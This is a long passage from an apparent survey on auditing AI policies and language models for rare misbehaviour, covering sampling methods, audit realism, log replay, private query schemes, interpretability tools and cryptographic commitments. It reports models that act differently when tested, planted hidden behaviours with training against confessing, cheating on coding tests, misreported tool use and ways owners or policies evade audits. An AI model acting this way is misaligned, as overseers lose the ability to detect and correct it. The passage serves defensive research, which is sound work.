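Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

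Angell and colleagues estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples by steering the model's activations to make it less safe. They sample answers from the steered model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. An auditor needs access to the model's internals to use this method.

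*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of an unsafe version. It regularly shifts effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. Since an unfinished answer is part of a language model's state, this is also a way of choosing states.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates if the auditor undersamples one type of failure. Suppose the robot also speeds past open lift doors, and the auditor samples those states a hundred times less often than they occur. Most audits would miss these cases and report too low a rate, but an audit that included one would count it a hundred times and probably report too high a rate.

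An auditor can also extrapolate from ordinary queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad output. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more queries, so they could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. The forecast depends on later queries coming from the same source as the tested ones, so it wouldn't reveal a policy that misbehaves only once deployed.

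### Why the two results don't conflict

Godinot and colleagues' theorem concerns what could be true of any model that matches the record, including one chosen after the audit. The agents in the search experiments couldn't change, so the researchers only had to find failures that already existed. They also had help deciding where to look, such as records of earlier versions or the ability to query the policy's network.

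Without such information, searching a fixed policy is no better than random sampling either. If 100 bad states are scattered among 10,000 without any pattern, no predictor can find them faster than chance. Failures from poor training usually have a pattern, because similar states cause similar mistakes. But a dishonest owner can put misconduct in states that the auditor's predictor rates as low-risk. The owner might also supply training records from versions that never misbehaved, which would make Uesato and colleagues' predictor useless.

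A fixed procedure for choosing states also lets an owner who knows it predict the queries. Yan and Zhang give an example in which the model could follow any rule and the auditor wants only a rough estimate of the current model's gap. A few random queries are enough for this, but a procedure without randomness may have to query more than half of the population, because some model gives innocent answers to exactly the queries it will make.

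It therefore makes sense to split the queries between a targeted search and a random draw. The search finds failures that follow a pattern, and the random draw limits how often a fixed policy can fail elsewhere without being detected. Neither helps if the owner changes the policy afterwards, unless the auditor keeps the audited states secret or can verify that the audited policy is the one in use.

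### Why targeted states are easier to recognise

Targeted sampling intentionally makes the audited states different from the states in use. In the importance-sampling example, raising the share of states near people from 2% to 50% creates a total variation distance of 0.48 between the two distributions.

Including extra states near people doesn't help a policy without memory detect the audit if those states are realistic. Such a policy can't tell that there are more of them than usual, so it could pass only by slowing down near people in the warehouse too, which is what the safety rule requires. A policy with memory could detect the audit by counting them. If states are independent, at least three of the first ten will be near people in about 95% of these audits, but in fewer than one in 1,000 sequences from real use.

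For language models, the dangerous situation itself can look like a test. In Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic, an auditing model invents scenarios and plays the user while another model responds. Anthropic has added a classifier that checks at each turn whether the auditing model's behaviour is realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They then showed a language model judge pairs of transcripts and asked which was the audit.

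In audits that tempted a model to cheat on a programming task, the judge mistook the audit for real use in 4.6% of pairs without the real materials and 32.8% with them. By the earlier AUROC formula, the distance between audits and real use is at least 0.70 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. A better judge might reveal a larger distance.

The real materials helped much less when the scenario was more dramatic. One such scenario gave the model information that it was about to be shut down and a chance to prevent it. Almost no pairs fooled the judge, even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the share of pairs that fooled the judge to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the new version raised it to 19.3%.

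The judge also tended to misclassify real conversations as tests when they contained harmful requests. This is partly reassuring for auditors, because a policy that behaves well whenever a situation looks dangerous enough to be a test will also behave well in many real dangerous situations.

Other cues are avoidable. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a tool for writing more natural messages raised the share of opening messages that fooled the judge from 23% to 47%, but whole conversations were as easy to recognise as before. The judge often cited harmful content and a story that developed too neatly. It rarely cited an overly neat story in real conversations, so auditors could remove this cue without making the scenario any less dangerous.

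Kissane and colleagues found that making their audits more realistic didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on programming tasks. They caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested, and that their audits may not have been realistic enough to show this.

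## Can audited states be hidden among ordinary ones?

Realistic states are of little use if the owner knows which ones the auditor will look at. Japanese regulators looked for scam ads in Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable database of ads on Meta's platforms. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2025), internal documents show that Meta removed more of these ads, but also tried to make problematic ones less "discoverable" for the regulators. According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Meta did this by tracking the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, running the same searches repeatedly, and deleting the scam ads that came up.

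Meta denies that it set out to mislead anyone. In Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters*, a spokesperson argues that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform. The deleted ads are gone from both, but if Meta's staff find ads to delete by running the same searches as regulators, the part of the library that regulators see becomes cleaner than the rest.

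The regulators needed to hide their queries from the owner. More realistic queries wouldn't have helped, because all the ads were real. In other audits, the policy must not recognise the audited states. A method that achieves one of these aims may not help with the other.

### Replaying logged states

An auditor can hide an audit from the policy by taking states from real use. OpenAI does this with language models before it releases them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a logged conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations with four earlier models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

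To find out whether replayed conversations look like tests, they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Six groups of traditional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% |

The total variation distance between the traditional evaluations and real use is at least 0.93. For replayed conversations, the lower bound is only 0.003, although a better detector might reveal a larger distance. A new model that recognised its own style might notice that an older model wrote the earlier replies in a replayed conversation, much as a policy might notice the distilled copy's mistakes in DAgger's states.

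For the warehouse robot, the auditor would feed the network recorded sensor readings up to a certain moment and log only its next action, because the later readings may not fit what the network does. Williams and colleagues also generate only one reply per conversation, and in early experiments they gained little by simulating more.

A log from the policy under audit already contains that policy's actions, so the auditor can search it for misconduct without replaying it. Replay is still a useful check on the owner, because a deterministic policy should repeat its logged actions exactly when given the same inputs and memory. A mismatch suggests that a different policy is producing the replayed actions.

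### Does behaviour in replay match behaviour in use?

OpenAI could check its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave by measuring the models again after release, which is a more direct test than asking whether a transcript looks real. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared replay with prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the selected prompts seven times. But for GPT-5.4, over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay was no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

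The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. They concluded that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, outdated conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

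An auditor who replayed these conversations would therefore have underestimated this behaviour about twentyfold, even though there was no sign that the model was trying to evade the audit. The state includes the tools and their results as well as the text of the conversation, and small differences in those tools or results can change what a policy does even if the transcript looks ordinary.

Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

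### Private logs, old logs and live tools

Logs of real use contain private information, so Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. For the main study they also left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. If a model misbehaved only with business customers, this audit would not have shown it. Removing identifying details could also leave traces that a policy might learn to recognise.

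Outside auditors usually can't get such logs. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. In 64% of comparisons, replaying WildChat still identified which of two models would misbehave less. OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their conversations may not share the sensitive ones, and that AI use has changed since then.

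Even private logs go out of date. The rate of a given misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in use than when the next model replaced it, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

An auditor who receives a log from the owner also has to trust how the owner selected the states. That selection can mislead even if every state is real, as in the attack by Laberge and colleagues.

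Replay becomes dangerous when a policy can act on the world. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the very damage the audit is meant to prevent, such as leaked data or deleted files. Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. In pairs of real and simulated continuations, this simulator at first fooled a judge only 11.6% of the time. They then gave it four kinds of help:

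- the original session, so that identical tool calls could get identical results
- the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the simulated continuation fooled the judge in 49.5% of pairs, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. But the researchers had the complete code for the sessions they tested, which were by OpenAI staff, and few outside auditors will have such good records.

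### Audits built from real materials

Replay covers only situations that have already occurred. An auditor who wants to know how a model responds to a rare temptation has to invent one, but can still place it in a real setting. When Kissane and colleagues supplied real prompts, tools and code, audits of programming tasks fooled the judge in 32.8% of pairs, well short of the 50% expected if the judge had no preference.

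Kissane and colleagues ran ten audits of each of five scenarios. In every scenario, the model had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test would fail no matter how the model changed the code. The judge compared each audit with 25 real sessions, all from one researcher's work with Claude Code. The result therefore shows how closely the audits resembled one programmer's fairly low-stakes sessions, and might be different for sessions at a hospital or a bank.

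With the real materials, the judge less often flagged the environment as too clean or the user's behavior as unrealistic. But it flagged tool results that contradicted each other slightly more often, probably because the auditing model had to keep track of a more complicated environment. In audits of chat models, example messages from real users made little difference.

Kissane and colleagues prefer asking a judge to compare pairs of transcripts over asking how realistic a single transcript seems, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes confident that real sessions were tests. But if all the real sessions are routine, a judge comparing pairs can simply pick the more dramatic transcript as the audit.

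Unlike Sonnet 4.5, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the more realistic audits. The error bars were large, so this is weak evidence that it behaved better in the less realistic audits because it recognised them as tests.

### Asking as an ordinary user

An owner can answer the auditor with a different policy even when the audited states are realistic. Regulators make this easier when they rely on an audit interface, a separate channel that the owner sets up for them. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor with no other source can't detect this manipulation if the false answers satisfy the fairness test.

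Their remedy is to collect some answers through the channel ordinary users use and compare them with answers from the audit interface. The two channels don't have to provide identical information. For example, a hiring system's audit interface might list each applicant's gender, while the public form asks only for a name. The auditor can guess gender from the ending of the name, which was right 94.2% of the time in their data. Some mismatches will come from wrong guesses even if the company is honest, so the auditor looks for more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain.

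In a simulation, a model gave women a favourable result 24% as often as men, although the rule required at least 80%. The company hid this by reversing about a third of the unfavourable results for women on the audit interface. An auditor who relied on that interface would have passed the company, but one who spent 127 of 750 queries on comparisons caught the reversals 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons, the auditor caught them almost every time.

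The auditor has to measure the accuracy of the guesses independently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that supplies this figure can understate it to make its manipulation look like ordinary guessing errors.

The method also fails if the company can recognise the auditor among its users. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors switch between internet addresses and imitate normal users. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers this problem for relays, companies that pass users' requests to a language model and may secretly substitute a different one. An auditor can query a relay through its public interface and compare the answers with those from a trusted source. But a relay that chooses a model separately for each request can make substitution rarer for the auditor than for ordinary users. A mismatch doesn't prove substitution, because an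 undisclosed search tool or other added component could also cause one.

The user channel hides who is asking but doesn't disguise the question, and a hundred thousand shuffled sensor readings would look strange from any account. A covert test can also have real consequences. In the warehouse, for example, an inspector in grey staff clothes could walk down an aisle during normal work. The robot would have no reason to treat this as an audit, but if it does speed near people, it could hit the inspector.

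### Checking answers against private knowledge

An auditor who can't observe the policy in use may still know what good answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has collected cases with known correct answers, such as whether a person has a job. The auditor sends these cases to the company, then checks the gap between two groups and counts the errors. A company that changes answers to close the gap will usually make more errors.

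The auditor has to keep this knowledge secret. The researchers prove that a company can always pass if it knows which sets of answers the auditor would consider plausible. At least one plausible set must be fair, since otherwise the auditor could declare the company unfair without asking it anything. The company can find a set that is both plausible and fair, and submit it.

Secrecy was of limited help. In experiments with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, companies could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points by altering their answers. For example, in an audit of 400 people, half from each group, a company can hide a 10-point gap by changing 20 answers. Even if all 20 changes turn correct answers into errors, the error rate rises by only five points, say from 15% to 20%. An auditor who doesn't know the honest model's accuracy can't easily identify that increase as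 manipulation.

Larger audits only sometimes solved the problem. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000 and set the limit on errors at the error rate of the best model they could train. The gap that a company could hide shrank to zero when the task was to recognise whether a celebrity was smiling, which is easy enough for the auditor to set a strict limit. In the three other settings shown, the company could still hide some unfairness in the largest audits. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the check never catches the best manipulation if the correct answers themselves show no gap, because changes that close the gap then take the company's answers no further from the truth.

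This weakness makes a safety audit useless. The auditor knows that the robot should drive slowly near people, and an owner who wants to hide speeding will report that it did. Comparing the record with correct answers can't expose the owner, because falsifying the record makes it look more correct. The auditor needs to know what the policy actually did.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

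In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues published R²esPIR, a protocol that responds to cases like Meta's, where the company knows the queries in advance. It lets the company see a large set of possible queries but not which of them count toward the audit.

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large *candidate set*, for example 2,000 loan applicants.
2. The company runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short cryptographic fingerprint of the table, so that it can't change the answers later without the auditor noticing.
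3. The auditor secretly draws a random subset of the candidates, say 400, and looks up their answers by *private information retrieval*, a kind of lookup that hides which entry someone is reading.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups in this subset and compares it with the permitted tolerance.

Suppose the auditor wants the third answer in a table of five. The auditor writes down 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, encrypts each number, and sends the list to the company. The company multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds up the results. The encryption allows this arithmetic without revealing the numbers. The total, which only the auditor can decrypt, is the third answer. The company performs the same calculation whichever answer the auditor wants, so it learns nothing about the choice.

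In the researchers' measurements, each lookup took only about a millisecond for a table of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. The auditor also learns no more about the company's model than in an ordinary audit of 400 queries, which may make companies more willing to accept the protocol.

### Canaries

The company can still falsify answers in the table. To detect this, Godinot and colleagues use *canaries*, audit queries whose true answers the auditor already knows from another source. If the company changes the answer to a canary, the auditor will notice.

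Suppose the company changes m of n answers, and the auditor has k canaries. Let q be the probability that the company fails to recognise a given canary and so treats it like any other query. The company changes the answer to any one canary with probability qm/n, so the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

In an ordinary audit, the company knows all 400 queries. With 200 people in each group, one changed answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point. If the gap exceeds the tolerance by one point, two changes are enough to pass. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance of catching the company is 1 − (1 − 0.8 · 2/400)^5, or about 2%. A 95% chance would require about 750 canaries, but the audit has only 400 queries.

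If the company doesn't know which 400 of the 2,000 candidates count, it has to reduce the gap across the whole set. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in the auditor's subset may happen to be larger than in the full set. Godinot and colleagues give the number of changes as

m = (g + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) · N_min,

where g is the amount by which the true gap exceeds the tolerance and δ is the risk of failing that the company accepts. The smaller group has n_min members in the subset and N_min in the candidate set. With g = 0.01, δ = 0.05, n_min = 200 and N_min = 1,000, the margin is 0.209 and the formula gives about 220 changes. This is 11% of the candidates, and the chance that five canaries catch the company rises to about 37%.

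### Enough changes, or the fewest possible?

Godinot and colleagues describe this formula as a lower bound on the company's effort, but their theorem proves only that 220 changes are enough to pass with 95% probability, not that fewer would fail. The auditor therefore can't treat 37% as a guaranteed chance of detection. The two changes in the ordinary audit, however, are a true minimum.

A rough calculation suggests that far fewer changes would be enough. If about half of each group is approved, the gap in a random subset of 400 varies around the gap in the full set with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. To pass with 95% probability, the company then needs a margin of about 7.4 points instead of 20.9, which takes about 84 changes. For an even chance of passing, it needs no margin.

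| Audit | Answers changed | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that five canaries catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company knows the 400 queries | 2 of 400 | 100% | 2% |
| Secret subset, number from the theorem | 220 of 2,000 | At least 95% | 37% |
| Secret subset, rough estimate | 84 of 2,000 | About 95% | 16% |
| Secret subset, no safety margin | 10 of 2,000 | About 50% | 2% |

Secrecy still helps the auditor because the company, uncertain about the draw, has to accept more risk of either failing or being exposed. Enlarging the candidate set doesn't add to this benefit. With ten times as many candidates, the company needs ten times as many changes under the formula, so the share of falsified answers and the chance of detection stay the same.

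The figure of 220 also assumes that the regulator tolerates a gap of at least 20.9 points, because the company can't reduce a gap below zero to create a larger margin. Suppose the tolerance is five points and the true gap is six. The company can remove the whole gap with 60 changes, and five canaries catch it about 11% of the time. By the same rough calculation, the company passes the fairness test about 74% of the time. An honest company with no gap would pass no more often, so an audit of 400 people is too small for such a strict tolerance.

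This problem affects the paper's experiments, in which a company tries to hide half of its gap. By the formula, the margin exceeded the tolerance in all seven settings, so the researchers instead counted the changes needed to remove the whole gap. Removing the whole gap takes twice as many changes as removing half, which explains why the protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection. For race in the COMPAS data, the chance of detection with 50 canaries was 90% with the protocol and 68% without it. For a set of social media posts in which the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates, the figures were 2.8% and 1.5%.

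### Good behaviour on every candidate

Keeping the audited subset secret does not help if the policy behaves well on the whole candidate set. Suppose the candidates are 100,000 states from the test hall, and the network slows the robot for yellow vests in all of them. The owner can then report every answer truthfully, and canaries from the hall will confirm this. Good answers on these states do not constrain what the policy does elsewhere, as in the random-sampling theorem of Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues.

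The candidates and the canaries should therefore both come from real use. Godinot and colleagues suggest that the auditor could get the true answers for canaries from crowdworkers or from the company's public interface. Crowdworkers can give the correct answer, but they don't know what the policy does. The COMPAS models in the experiments were only 66% to 67% accurate, so about a third of the canaries labelled by crowdworkers would wrongly incriminate an honest company.

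The public interface provides the policy's own answers, but a company that keeps logs can check which candidates someone has already submitted there. It can then answer those truthfully and falsify the others, which reduces q towards zero. The auditor could prevent this by drawing all the candidates from logged traffic, because every candidate would then have a record of an earlier query and the company couldn't use that record to identify the canaries.

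The detection formula also assumes that the company is as likely to change the answer to a canary as to any other query. This assumption is reasonable for bias, since a company can close a gap by changing many different answers. But the robot's owner would change only the answers that show speeding near people. An auditor would never catch the owner with a canary from a moment when the robot drove slowly. A canary from a recorded violation could work, but an auditor with such a recording has already found misconduct. The canary would then be useful only for proving that the owner is falsifying answers and that the rest of the table is therefore unreliable too.

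Godinot and colleagues consider a stronger alternative in which the auditor sends encrypted inputs and the company runs its model on them without being able to read them. The company would never see a candidate set, but computing on encrypted inputs is slow and often requires changes to the model. Encryption would hide the inputs only from the company's staff and servers. The network's calculation would still depend on the colour of the vests, so a network with a test detector could still switch its behaviour unless the inputs came from real use.

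## What can an auditor do besides sampling states?

Even with a realistic sample of states, an auditor has to infer what the policy does in other states. There are four ways to rely less on this inference. The owner can run the distilled copy instead of the original policy, or the auditor can examine the policy's internals. Cryptographic checks can confirm that the policy in use is the one that was audited, and the auditor can keep comparing the policy with its copy after the audit.

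### Putting the copy in charge

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce trees that replace the original network. Suppose the warehouse robot runs on the tree that the auditor distilled in the test hall. Any proof about the tree then applies to the policy that drives the robot. The network never sped past anyone in the hall, so the record gave the tree no examples of speeding near people to imitate.

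The tree can still make mistakes. Everyone in the hall wore a yellow vest, so the questions "is a person within three metres?" and "is a yellow vest within three metres?" separate the recorded states equally well. If the learning algorithm selects the second, the tree will speed past staff in grey, just as the network does. But an auditor who reads the tree can see the question about vests, and a solver can find a state in which the tree breaks the rule.

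The main cost is performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares networks with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves.

| Simulated task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running on two legs (half-cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

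The trees matched or beat the networks on the easier tasks but lost about half of the reward on the last two. The study suggests that the limit on leaves may have been too tight for those tasks. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree that came much closer to their network on half-cheetah, with a reward of 4,014 compared with 4,189. But their network was less than half as good as the one in the table, and their tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read.

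In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. These almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average fell short of them on simulated robots and Atari games. Some solved Pong, where a state consists of 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, where it consists of 180. Imitation itself may be part of the problem. According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), a small tree that imitates a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its limited capacity ineffectively.

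An owner could also use a readable program from the start instead of an opaque policy. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write controllers as ordinary Python programs. For Atari games, the model revised its program after each game, using a record of play. On three of six games, the programs beat a standard reinforcement learning method trained for 20 million steps. For simulated robots, the model wrote formulas for useful quantities, such as body posture, and a random search fitted the weights that turn those quantities into motor commands. The half-cheetah ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The walker moved only three metres, and the humanoid finished slightly behind its starting point, collecting reward mainly for staying upright.

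These programs need a list of objects or joint positions as input and can't work directly from images. The robot controllers can also use the time since the start of the run, as the Fiat 500X's timer did. In a short program, at least, an auditor can see how this time affects the output.

A distilled decision tree or program might control a warehouse robot acceptably if the robot has only a few dozen sensor readings. No such substitute comes close to replacing a language model, so the auditor has to work with the model itself.

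### Looking inside the policy

The firmware study could find Volkswagen's device because it was ordinary code. To find a test detector in a trained network, an auditor has to study its weights or activations.

An auditor can try to formally verify a small control network directly, but this can be slow. Bastani and colleagues computed how far the readings in Atari Pong could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for a decision tree. For a network, a specialised solver took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

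In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested inspection tools on language models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to admit to the behaviour, which made 56 models in all. An investigator agent, itself a language model, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

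With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them uses the model's internals. With each tool, a second language model writes many varied prompts. The audited model then continues a raw text, writes the user's next message, or completes an answer that the tool has started.

Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate was almost four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest group, which had also learned from example conversations, nine of the full set of 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised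 it by more than 2.1 points.

One reason is that a tool can produce false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to misbehaviour it didn't have, which the agent then spent its effort investigating. The agent also failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool found internal features in this model related to the problems' input and output formats, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles.

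One planted behaviour resembles a test detector. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote some from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A language model can thus reveal the situations that change its behaviour. The robot's network outputs only driving commands, so this method wouldn't work on it.

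In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since found a better way to use access to the weights. They trained hundreds of variants of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a small add-on that makes any of the variants describe its own behaviour. On AuditBench, an agent with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time. In their comparison, the next-best tool reached 53%, and the best earlier tool with access to the internals reached 44%. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool.

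The add-on works less well if the behaviour was already in the base model when the add-on's training began, as it would be for an auditor who receives only a finished model. In two tests of this case, the share of answers that mentioned the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. The add-on also revealed 16 of 52 behaviours in a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, but never the aim behind them.

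No inspection can rule out every hidden switch. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof that, for one type of model, a designer can plant a secret trigger that no efficient test can detect, even a test with access to all the weights and training data. The proof covers a specific construction and assumes a mathematical problem is hard, so it doesn't show that inspection usually fails.

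### What extra access buys

Access to a policy's internals can also help an auditor who suspects that the owner is falsifying the answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied this with 1,500 small classifiers trained on synthetic data with five input features. In their setup, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, choosing the most similar input for which the model gives the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

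The researchers trained detectors on honest and false responses from about 1,050 of the classifiers and tested them on about 240 others. The table adds up the average gain from each level of access. A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than chance.

| What the auditor receives | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|
| The yes-or-no answer | 0.50 |
| Also the model's raw score | 0.58 |
| Also the activations of the last hidden layer | 0.64 |
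| Also those of the middle hidden layer | 0.64 |
| Also those of the first hidden layer | 0.69 |

With only yes-or-no answers, no number of queries helped. Activations help because they come from the substituted input and may not match the query. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains information that later layers have lost. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little, and larger detectors rarely did better.

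A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 provides only weak evidence for an accusation. These averages include very small detectors and samples, and nobody knows whether the figures carry over to large models. The order of the gains is probably more informative than their size.

Access mattered much less for estimating the gap between two groups, where more queries typically reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor should therefore ask for more states to find out how often the robot speeds, and for activations if they doubt the answers.

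Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 for the type of lie in the training data but 0.67 for new types, and close to chance for one of them. A detector of falsified answers could have the same weakness, because an owner can falsify answers in a way the detector wasn't trained on.

An auditor with a full copy of the weights wouldn't need a detector, because they could check the reported answer by rerunning the query. Owners are reluctant to hand over their weights, but they can prove the answer is right without doing so.

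### Tying the policy in use to the audited one

The owner first publishes a *commitment*, which is a fingerprint of the policy's weights, calculated like the fingerprint of the answer table in R²esPIR. It doesn't reveal the weights. For any decision, the owner can then supply a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed policy produced this output from this input, which reveals nothing else. In an example from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a bank uses such proofs to convince an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model.

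Proving an entire calculation can take a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter method in which the owner commits to every intermediate value in the network's calculation. The verifier then picks a random path from an output back to the inputs and checks each value on it against the weights and the values that feed into it. Checking one path can miss a false value elsewhere, so a verifier would presumably want to check several.

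Commitments stop the owner from replacing the policy after the audit. They also expose an owner who uses one policy to answer the auditor and another to control the robots, as long as the auditor demands proofs for decisions made in the warehouse as well as in the hall.

These proofs don't rule out a switch inside the committed policy. If the robot's network drives slowly in the hall and fast in the warehouse, the proofs from both places would correctly show that the same network chose both speeds.

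It also matters whether the developer commits to a model before or after seeing the audit cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) considers an insurer that wants to deny claims and obtains the audit cases before it commits to a model. The insurer builds a training set from the audit cases with their correct decisions, and surrounds each one with almost identical cases labelled "deny". An ordinary learning algorithm then produces a decision tree that decides every audit case correctly and denies nearly everyone else. In one experiment, a model built in a similar way passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but was right on less than 30% of new cases from the same source.

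The insurer could even prove that it had trained the model correctly, because only the training data were rigged. Adding extra copies of the audit cases also let the data pass common statistical tests. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

This doesn't contradict the total variation bound, even though the new cases came from the same source as the audited ones. Once the insurer knows the list of audit cases, the relevant audit distribution is the list itself, and almost no real cases are on it.

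Luck and colleagues' solution is for the owner to commit to a model before the auditor draws new cases at random. The owner then proves how that model performs on them. With 10,000 cases, the test wrongly passes or fails a model at most once in 1,000 audits, but a model that passes may exceed the permitted error rate by up to four percentage points. With 40,000 cases, that margin falls to two points.

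A limit of four percentage points is too loose for rare misconduct, since a robot that should never speed near people could do so in 4% of states. The auditor can set a tighter limit by failing the policy for a single violation. If 10,000 states contain no violations, the auditor can rule out a violation rate above about 0.07%, with the same one-in-1,000 risk of a wrong pass. But neither limit applies to the warehouse if all the states come from the test hall.

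A proof also can't show that the recorded input is genuine, that the robot's sensors worked properly, or that its motors carried out the command. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* therefore requires separate checks on the source of the inputs and the integrity of the deployed system.

### Comparing the policy and the copy in use

The auditor can keep the distilled copy after the audit and run it alongside the policy in the warehouse. The policy drives the robot, the copy only calculates what it would have done with the same readings, and the auditor logs every disagreement. The audited states are then the same states the policy acts on, so a test detector in the policy couldn't distinguish them.

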